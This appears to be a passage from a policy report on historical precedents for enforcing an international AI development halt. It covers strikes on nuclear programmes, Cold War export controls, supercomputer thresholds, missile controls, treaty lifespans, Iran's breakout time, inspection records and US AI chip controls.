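### Lost equipment and lost knowledge

A country building its first enrichment plant has to learn how. Its engineers try designs that fail, look for suppliers and train operators. Bombing the finished plant leaves most of what they learned intact, so a second plant takes only about as long as the construction of the first, plus any time the country spends on hiding it better. If the first plant took six years of learning and four of construction, the country would lose about four of those ten years.

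Braut-Hegghammer expects attacks to delay advanced programmes least, because a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in doing so. A beginner may decide that starting again costs too much, or fail to find a supplier. Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that Iran would recover quickly from an attack because it had the skilled people and relied less on foreign help than Iraq or Syria had.

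Attackers can also kill a programme's experts. Albright told Reuters that everyone agrees "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". By know-how he means practical skill, which Libya lacked even though it had Khan's centrifuge designs. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and Albright thinks this makes it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. No one has published a convincing estimate of how many years of delay the killings caused. The delay depends on how many less senior engineers learned the same skills, which outsiders can hardly know.

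Bombing a covert AI project's data centre would destroy its chips, and if the coalition controlled the supply of new ones, the project might be unable to rebuild, as Syria was. But a trained model is like Iran's enriched uranium in that most of the work has already gone into it, and it is even easier to move. If the project had kept a copy elsewhere, it would lose only the capacity to train further and to run the model on those chips.

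### Whether repeated attacks add up

Some defenders of force accept that each attack causes only a short delay, but argue that short delays are enough. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, says that the Osirak raid "merely set back" Saddam's programme, but that the delay lasted until the Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections ended the programme for good. On this view, an attacker who can find and destroy each new plant before it is finished can delay a programme indefinitely. Iran began its centrifuge work in 1985 and, after decades of sabotage, killings and air strikes, is not known to have a bomb. But it also spent some of those years under negotiated limits and apparently chose to stop work on a warhead, so attacks do not account for the whole delay.

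The argument depends on later attacks working as well as earlier ones. Suppose the first buys *D* months and each later one buys a fraction *q* of the one before. However many attacks follow, the total cannot exceed

*D ÷ (1 − q)*

months. If the first attack buys twelve months and each later one half as much as the last, an endless series buys two years. If each buys 80 per cent as much, the series buys five. Only if *q* stays close to one do repeated attacks add up to decades.

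There are good reasons to expect *q* to fall. After 1981 Iraq learned from the KGB how to disguise and disperse its factories, and in 1991 the American-led coalition missed much of the programme. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid, concludes that it brought Israel a one-time benefit, because later targets would be scattered and better protected. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more building work in 2026 than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site in Iran. However, the Pentagon has been testing bombs that may penetrate deeper than those it dropped in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026).

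Better bombs could restore some of the lost effect, but the attacker would still need to know where to aim. Ben-Yishai writes in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving into the site since autumn 2025. He thinks an attack would still require proof of nuclear activity inside, new stocks of American bunker-busting bombs and planning accurate to within metres.

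## Export controls on computers, machine tools and missiles

Nuclear weapons programmes are few and depend on plants that hardly anyone else needs, whereas AI chips are commercial products. Export controls on computers, machine tools and rocket engines may therefore be a closer precedent for controlling AI chips, because Western governments tried to keep these goods from rivals while firms sold similar ones to ordinary customers.

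### How CoCom worked

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom. By 1989 its seventeen members included Japan and most of NATO. Officials from the member countries met regularly in Paris and agreed on lists of goods that none of them would freely sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery. A parallel arrangement covered exports to China.

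CoCom was not based on a treaty. A government that wanted to sell a listed item asked the committee for an exception, and the other members could block the sale. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) points out that CoCom's successor lacks this power. Each government policed its own firms. *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry) says that only the United States also controlled the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

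Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw three lessons from CoCom: its lists of banned technology tended to grow, the Soviet Union obtained much of that technology anyway, and enforcement divided the allies.

The control lists grew because almost any advanced industry is useful to an army. In 1976 an influential American report argued that governments should control the know-how to make a product more than the product itself. It also recommended controls on computers in ordinary commercial use, because they prepared Soviet users to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to restrict personal computers too. CoCom's members had already been asking for thousands of exceptions a year. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list,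 and less well afterwards.

In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a department to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were working on this, some 60 of them from the consulate near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75 per cent of their militarily significant Western technology through intelligence operations.

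The worst quarrel among the allies concerned a pipeline that European firms were helping the Soviet Union to build. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to firms outside the United States. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, even though the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so Lind and Mastanduno expect allies to be harder to keep united today.

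### How much of the Soviet lag the controls caused

Judging by peak speed, the Soviet Union was around ten years or more behind the United States in series-produced supercomputers. Its most powerful series-produced machine, the Elbrus-2, appeared in the mid-1980s and had a peak speed of 94 million FLOP a second (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995, *Building on the Basics*). The American Cray-1, released in 1976, had a peak speed of 160 million.

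American officials made two conflicting estimates of the American lead in electronics. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export-control work, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to a lead of about 2 to 5 years. The Defense Department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and had fallen to 4 to 6 years by the mid-1980s. It attributed the fall to Soviet acquisition of Western technology, which it knew about from documents that a KGB engineer had passed to the West.

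Neither estimate measures the delay that controls caused. Mountain estimated a lead of two to five years, but it had several causes, so on his figures controls accounted for at most that much. The later calculation is about the effect of leaks. If it is right, smuggling and spying saved the Soviet Union about six years, and an embargo without leaks would have kept it about ten years behind. But Soviet engineers must have made some progress on their own, and the department that made the calculation wanted stricter controls.

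Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Installing new equipment put factory managers' production quotas at risk. Soviet planners also relied on copying, and by the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant, Western firms had newer technology. Galeev and Sastry add that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee might all compete for the same smuggled IBM computer. The Soviet Union used computers so badly that it would probably have lagged even under free trade.

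Other writers rate the controls more highly. The economist Philip Hanson, author of a standard 1981 book on the subject, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although they describe enforcement as its great weakness. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the very poor state of Soviet-bloc technology that outsiders found after 1989 as evidence that the controls worked, but bad management would explain it equally well.

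The favourable view of export controls is most convincing for supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used one during the Cold War, and called the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations". Sellers could easily keep track of the machines because only a handful of firms made them, each one cost tens of millions of dollars, and the maker's own staff usually installed and serviced it.

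### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's most notorious failure involved machine tools. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg supplied the controls. The rules forbade the sale, but the Japanese trade ministry recorded the machines as older models that were not on CoCom's control lists, and Norwegian officials recorded Kongsberg's equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers' engineers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

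The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they cut smoother and therefore quieter propellers for submarines. NATO found the quieter submarines much harder to track. The United States uncovered the sale only in 1987, several years after the machines arrived, and then imposed sanctions on both suppliers. The Soviets had paid about $17 million for the machines, and American estimates of the cost of regaining the lost advantage ran into the billions.

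Those estimates probably overstate the machines' effect. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines were in use, partly because an American naval spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. It is also impossible to say how many years the ban had delayed the Soviet Union before Toshiba broke it, because nobody knows when Soviet engineers would have built a comparable machine.

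Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment. One tolerated violation thus led to a worse one. Under an AI agreement, a chip-making firm that saw a competitor selling secretly would be tempted to do the same.

### Thresholds for supercomputers

US export controls on fast computers in the 1990s are the closest precedent for a limit on computing power. Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. By then several countries were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department gave up controlling the simplest ones. From then on, the government had to draw a line between ordinary computers and those it still wanted to control.

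In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control them jointly. At first their officials kept an unpublished list of about ten machines and added new ones that exceeded 100 million FLOP a second. In 1991 they replaced the list with a general threshold based on a measure that CoCom had adopted the year before.

The measure was composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One MTOPS was roughly a million FLOP a second. Exporters calculated a machine's score from how fast each processor could carry out different kinds of operation, how long the numbers were that it could handle at once, and how many processors the machine had. The calculation needed no test run and did not depend on the buyer's software, but it largely ignored memory and the speed of the connections between processors, which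 often determine how fast a real problem runs.

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four groups. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy practically none. The table's thresholds from 1996 onwards applied to an intermediate group that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Computers above this level needed a licence or special safeguards |
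|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |

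The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten and a half years, doubling about every 13 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many exceeded the level at which a Chinese civilian buyer had needed a licence eight years earlier.

Officials mostly raised the limit to keep up with the market. They reportedly chose 190,000 MTOPS because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new processors would reach that level. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the congressional audit office GAO, found that the government had justified the increase by the availability of such computers and had not fully assessed the effects on national security, although the law required it to.

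The American government also had trouble checking where computers went. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a nearby commercial centre. In 1997 a Chinese military research institute bought an American computer through a Hong Kong dealer and had to return it. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998, and by January 2002 American officials were about 700 inspections behind.

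### The test for a workable threshold

In 1995 the US government asked Goodman and colleagues, a team at Stanford University, whether any threshold still made sense. They reasoned that export controls on computers rest on three premises. Some important military problems must require a very fast computer, a hostile country must have the skill to use one for such a problem, and governments must be able to control who gets it. A useful threshold therefore has to satisfy

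*performance that nobody can control < threshold < performance that a dangerous use requires*

The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that a hostile country could build or secretly buy despite the controls. The team judged which Western machines were beyond control by considering their size, age and price, the number sold, whether independent dealers sold them and whether a buyer could upgrade them. Manufacturers' estimates of how many units they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The team assumed that nobody could control a model two years after its launch, once a second-hand market had developed.

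Upgrades were a particular problem. A buyer could order a small version of a workstation that fell below the threshold, then add processor boards until it exceeded the limit, and the manufacturer might never find out.

To set the upper bound, the team asked engineers and military users for the smallest computer that could do their work. In mid-1995 the team put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including the development of sonar sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including detailed weather forecasts for military operations, began at about 10,000. This still left room for a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS.

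A threshold high enough to enforce would not have protected much, because many military research tasks needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS machine. The team found that computer controls would have little or no effect on a country developing its first nuclear weapons, although they might hinder more advanced designs. The government then set the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers but only 2,000 for military ones, which was well below the level the team thought enforceable.

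The room for a threshold was also shrinking from both sides. Ordinary computers were getting faster, and better algorithms were reducing the computation that a given military problem required. If the lower bound *F* rises at a yearly rate *g*, and the requirement *R* falls at a yearly rate *a*, the use stays out of reach for

*t = ln(R ÷ F) ÷ (g + a)*

years. The team expected the lower bound to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. Starting from 4,500 in mid-1995, that implies a *g* of at least 0.28. A use that required 10,000 MTOPS would then have stayed out of reach for just under three years, even if its requirement never fell. If algorithms reduced the requirement by 10 per cent a year, the controls would have gained about two years. In AI the compute requirement has fallen much faster than that.

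### How clusters closed the gap

The calculation above treats each computer as a separate machine, but a user can link many ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a problem among them. Goodman and colleagues knew this in 1995, when studies had found that about 16 linked workstations could match more expensive systems on many problems. They still based their lower bound on single machines, because the links within a cluster were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Although clusters did well when each computer could work on its own part of a problem, they did badly on problems such as weather forecasting, in which the computers had to exchange results constantly.

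In 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Such a cluster was two and a half times as powerful as the largest single machine that China could buy without a licence after the government raised its threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. If the lower bound had risen steadily from 4,500 MTOPS in 1995 to 70,000 in 1999, a use requiring 10,000 would have become feasible in little more than a year.

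GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) concluded that controls on individual machines could no longer keep countries of concern from high-performance computing. It included a photograph of a cluster of linked computers at a research centre in India. Specialists at Los Alamos told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running them was harder. Without software from a manufacturer, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. A country that used clusters because it could not buy a supercomputer was therefore still at some disadvantage, mostly in extra labour and inconvenience.

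India had already responded to restrictions by building its own supercomputers. In 1986 it received an American Cray for weather forecasting, but the conditions of the sale kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers disliked these conditions and the high price of foreign machines, so they built their own from Western processors that anyone could buy. By 1992 they had a machine with 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion FLOP a second. They installed more than 30 machines from this family, including some in Canada, Germany and Britain. The restrictions thus delayed Indian scientists by six years at most, and helped create a new supplier.

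Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the Stanford analysis in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and found the controls still viable but much weaker. They had difficulty finding military uses that satisfied all three premises. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the law required him to.

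The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) with a measure based on peak speed at high-precision arithmetic. AI training mostly uses low-precision arithmetic, so the newer controls on AI chips needed different measures.

The draft AI agreement deals with clustering more directly. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to the total of all chips kept together or networked, so linking many small machines would not avoid it. A violator would have to spread chips over separate sites and hide the connections between them. Slow connections limited what clusters could do in the 1990s, and a covert AI project would depend on methods for training over slow connections, which the draft bans anyone from developing.

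### Missiles

Governments also use a performance threshold to control missiles. In April 1987 the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its members agreed to refuse almost all exports of rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They chose 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead. The guidelines also cover satellite launch rockets, because much of the technology is the same. They are voluntary, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

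The best-known success of the Missile Technology Control Regime is the cancellation of the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq began developing together in the mid-1980s. They wanted it to carry about 500 kilograms some 1,000 kilometres. The project relied heavily on West German and other European firms, and after 1987 the United States pressed those firms' governments to stop them. In 1988 American authorities arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California who was trying to send missile materials to Egypt. Egypt withdrew from the project soon afterwards. Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with the United States and had little money for missiles. His government froze the project in 1990, cancelled it in 1991 and joined the regime in 1993.

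The Condor II never entered service, so the full delay that supplier controls would have caused is unknown. The controls clearly made the missile slower and more expensive to develop, but Argentina's debts and Menem's foreign policy may have been enough to end it. Iraq had longer-range missiles even without the Condor II. Its engineers had modified Soviet Scud missiles to fly about 600 kilometres, and Iraq fired them at Iranian cities in 1988 and at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

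India's experience is better evidence of how long a determined country can take without foreign help. In January 1991 its space agency ordered cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet organisation Glavkosmos. These engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which gives a rocket's upper stage much more thrust from each kilogram of fuel, but engineers must keep the hydrogen below about minus 253 degrees Celsius. The United States said the sale violated the missile regime and imposed sanctions on both organisations in May 1992. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the technology, though it still sold India finished engines.

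India began developing its own engine in 1994. The engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, twenty and a half years after the Russian refusal. The refusal accounts for only part of that time, because Indian engineers would have needed years to learn to make the engine even with Russian help. India first launched a rocket with one of the Russian-built engines in 2001. If the original deal would have let India fly its own copy by then, the refusal delayed India by about 13 years. Having Russian engines in stock may also have made the work less urgent.

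The refusal delayed India's missiles much less. Cryogenic engines work well in satellite launchers but are poorly suited to missiles, because a crew must fill the tanks with extremely cold fuel shortly before launch. India used solid fuel for its long-range missiles and in 2012 tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, almost two years before its cryogenic engine worked. The denial delayed the engine for a very long time but did not stop India from developing the military capability that the regime was meant to prevent.

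The delays in the table below are rough estimates. The last column gives the confidence that the barrier itself caused the delay.

| Technology | Barrier | Years of delay | Confidence that the barrier caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet microelectronics | CoCom lists | at most 2–5, on Mountain's estimate | low, because Soviet planning also held the industry back |
| Soviet milling machines for propellers | CoCom lists, until Toshiba's sale | unknown | low, because nobody knows when the Soviets would have made their own |
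| Military uses requiring 10,000 MTOPS | US computer thresholds | about 1–3 from 1995 | moderate for uses that ran well on clusters, lower for the rest |
| Indian supercomputers | US conditions on the use of imported machines | at most 6 | moderate, because high prices also limited imports |
| Condor II missile | supplier controls and US pressure | never completed | moderate, because Argentina also lacked money and changed its foreign policy |
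| Indian cryogenic engine | Russian refusal under US pressure | about 13 | moderate, because Russian-built engines made the work less urgent |

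## How long control agreements lasted and how often they caught violations

An AI halt would end if a covert project succeeded or if governments abandoned the agreement. The lifespans of earlier agreements are therefore separate evidence about how long a halt could last. CoCom lasted 45 years, but its members were allies with a common opponent, whereas an AI halt would have to bind rivals.

| Agreement | Main limit | In force | Years | How it ended, or present state |
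|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice in 1934 because it wanted parity |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | spread of nuclear weapons | since 1970 | 56 | in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | all biological weapons | since 1975 | 51 | in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1988–2019 | 31 | the US withdrew after accusing Russia of a violation |
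| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 | 15 | expired on schedule |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | 15 | expired after one extension |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's uranium enrichment and plutonium | 2016–2018 | 2 | the US left; the deal formally expired in 2025 |

The hazard calculation used for bomb programmes also applies to treaties. Five of the seven agreements ended, and the seven were in force for a combined total of about 185 years. That gives a hazard of 2.7 per cent a year and a median life of 26 years. Because only five agreements ended, the 95 per cent interval for the median is wide, from about 11 to 79 years. Even that range is too narrow, because these are famous agreements and not a random sample.

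The two treaties still in force required relatively little of the leading powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and most of the others had no plans to build any. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. The Washington, INF, START I and New START treaties limited weapons that the leading powers still valued, and none of them is still in force. These four lasted a combined 75 years, which implies a hazard of 5.4 per cent a year and a median life of 13 years. The draft AI agreement belongs with them, since it would stop the United States and China from developing a technology that both want.

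The Washington treaty came closest to a halt. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy scrapped old battleships, cancelled most of those under construction and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the pause until the end of 1936. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, and the navies competed to build those instead. Japan had also accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and its navy came to resent the ratio.

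How long an agreement lasts also depends on the term written into it. START I had a term of fifteen years, and New START had ten with an option of five more. Both lasted as long as their texts allowed. New START took effect fourteen months after START I expired. Good Authority's *Good to Know* puts the series of bilateral arms treaties between Washington and Moscow at nearly half a century, much longer than any one of them lasted. An AI halt could likewise outlive its first agreement if governments kept negotiating new ones.

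That series ended on 5 February 2026, when New START expired. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits informally for another year, but the United States did not formally reply (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). It wanted a new treaty that covered more Russian weapons and dealt with China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part in nuclear disarmament talks at that stage. In late September, the Kremlin was still calling talks with the United States "long overdue" (The News International, 2026, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*).

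The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference deadlocked over Iran in May 2026, the third such conference in a row to fail. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the earlier two failures to American objections in 2015 and Russian objections in 2022.

### The Iran deal and its one-year breakout time

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the limits took effect in January 2016. *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (Defense One, 2020), by a former US nuclear security official, explains that American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb, to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. A year would give other governments time to respond.

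Breakout time depends mainly on how much enrichment work remains and how fast the centrifuges can do it:

*breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)*

Engineers measure this work in separative work units. One bomb needs about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, by the IAEA's standard. Making that much takes roughly 5,400 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent, the level the deal allowed. If one of Iran's first-generation centrifuges does about 0.9 units a year, the formula gives these times:

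| Centrifuges running | Stock of uranium gas at 3.67 per cent | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 1,250 kg or more | 1 month |
| 19,000 | 300 kg | 3 months |
| 5,060 | 1,250 kg or more | 4 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 12 months |

The last row matches the deal. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium. Cutting only the centrifuges or only the stock would have left breakout time at three or four months, so the negotiators needed both limits. The calculation is rough because it leaves out how long engineers would need to rearrange the centrifuges and how many would break.

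The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at two to three months before the first interim agreement in 2013. Iran was then running more than 10,000 centrifuges and had some uranium enriched to 20 per cent. The 2015 deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent for fifteen years, restricted work on better centrifuges and blocked the plutonium route to a bomb by requiring Iran to redesign an unfinished reactor.

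The one-year figure covered only the plants that Iran had declared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants, which the deal relied on wider inspections to find. US intelligence thought in 2015 that the remaining work on a weapon would take Iran about a year, but that Iran could do this work while it was enriching uranium.

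Even with full compliance, the one-year margin would have been temporary. The limits on centrifuges were due to start expiring in January 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) used Iran's confidential plan for the later years to calculate that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. Breakout time fell from twelve months to between three and six by June 2020, and to as little as one week by March 2022. By then a return to the deal would no longer have restored the full year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. In February 2021 Iran also stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required.

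The one-year margin therefore lasted about three and a half years instead of ten. The IAEA reported the breaches as they happened, but governments could not agree on how to restore the limits. France, Germany and Britain had UN sanctions reimposed in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium like Iran's, but in November 2026 Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

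A long breakout time is useful only if governments act on the warning, and a country with a short one may not build a bomb. Iran spent about three years within weeks of having enough material for a bomb, yet US intelligence judged in 2025 that it was not building one. Even so, some proposals for an AI halt use breakout time as a design target.

### How often inspectors caught violations

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well governments and international agencies had detected violations of nuclear agreements. It divided the agreements into three groups: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure.

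This record is encouraging, but it rests on few cases. Baker found almost no case of a state pursuing the bomb while the IAEA's stricter protocol applied to it. The exception was Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. He found one accusation of serious secret cheating under the American and Russian treaties with extensive inspections, which concerned Russia's banned missile. With only two cases, a system that missed half of all violations would still have a one-in-four chance of catching both.

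The test-ban sensors have a longer record, and they detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But North Korea announced its tests, and an underground explosion is much easier to detect from abroad than a hidden factory or data centre.

The IAEA's older safeguards worked well at declared sites, and Baker found no state that had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from one. They were much worse at finding secret sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under these safeguards without the agency noticing. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. This suggests that inspectors enforcing an AI halt could monitor chips in declared data centres fairly reliably, and that the main danger would be chips that never entered the monitoring system.

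Baker concludes that inspectors need tips from national intelligence agencies when they look for secret sites. Even with the stricter protocol, the IAEA is slow to rule such sites out. In 2021 it still had not finished its evaluations for 60 of the 132 states covered by the protocol.

Any such record leaves out undetected violations. Baker thinks there have probably been few, because governments that build a bomb usually want others to know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, since a government could benefit from a powerful system without announcing it.

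Detection did not always restore compliance. In 1992 the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Despite long negotiations, North Korea tested a bomb fourteen years later. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a missile that Russia had begun testing several years earlier. Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile, and the treaty ended in 2019.

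Inspections can also stop before a treaty does. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases under New START in early 2020, at first because of the pandemic and later because relations broke down. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a later assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024, but the United States could not be sure without inspections.

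### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre near Baghdad, to check the declared reactor fuel. For most of the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors confirmed that all the declared fuel was still there. They were right, but Iraq was already planning to seize that fuel to build a bomb quickly, and its secret enrichment work was outside the inspectors' remit.

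National intelligence agencies also missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two on its target list. Inspectors who entered Iraq after its defeat identified about twenty.

Baker traces the failure to the negotiations over safeguards around 1970. Diplomats reportedly assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that most countries could not build a complete set of them. They also thought that governments would never accept inspectors with wide access, and that the IAEA had no good way to search. Some of these assumptions were reasonable at the time, but the agreements were hard to change once the assumptions no longer held.

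After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. It adopted a stricter protocol in 1997, but each state had to accept it separately, and some still have not. An AI agreement would need faster fixes if dangerous systems required less and less compute. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system that governments can expand quickly.

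### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Within two years it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. The programme's military and civilian parts together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

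In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found that explanation plausible, and nobody could inspect the plant to settle the matter. The decisive evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention entered into force.

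The convention's 51 years in force therefore include a long period in which one of its leading members was violating it on a huge scale. To estimate how long an AI halt would last, let *c* be the yearly chance that the agreement collapses and *s* the yearly chance that a covert project succeeds. If both are constant and independent, the median length of the halt is approximately

*ln 2 ÷ (c + s)*

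years. With the 5.4 per cent hazard of the four great-power arms treaties and no covert success, the median is 13 years. Adding a 5 per cent yearly chance of covert success, a figure chosen only for illustration, reduces it to less than 7.

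## Controls on AI chips since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the only technology-denial regime yet applied to AI hardware, so they provide the only direct evidence of how well a government can keep such chips from a determined buyer.

### The rules and their reversals

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules. Before 2022 it had restricted sales to particular companies, including the Chinese firm Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 it began to require a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance levels, or much of the equipment for making such chips.

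Since October 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, which is above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, to keep selling to China.

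| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | tighter |
| October 2023 | new performance measure, wider scope | tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | tighter, but abandoned in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | licences for the H20 | tighter |
| July 2025 | end of the H20 restriction | looser |
| September 2025 | controls on affiliates of blacklisted firms | tighter, but suspended since November 2025 |
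| January 2026 | case-by-case licences for the H200 | looser |
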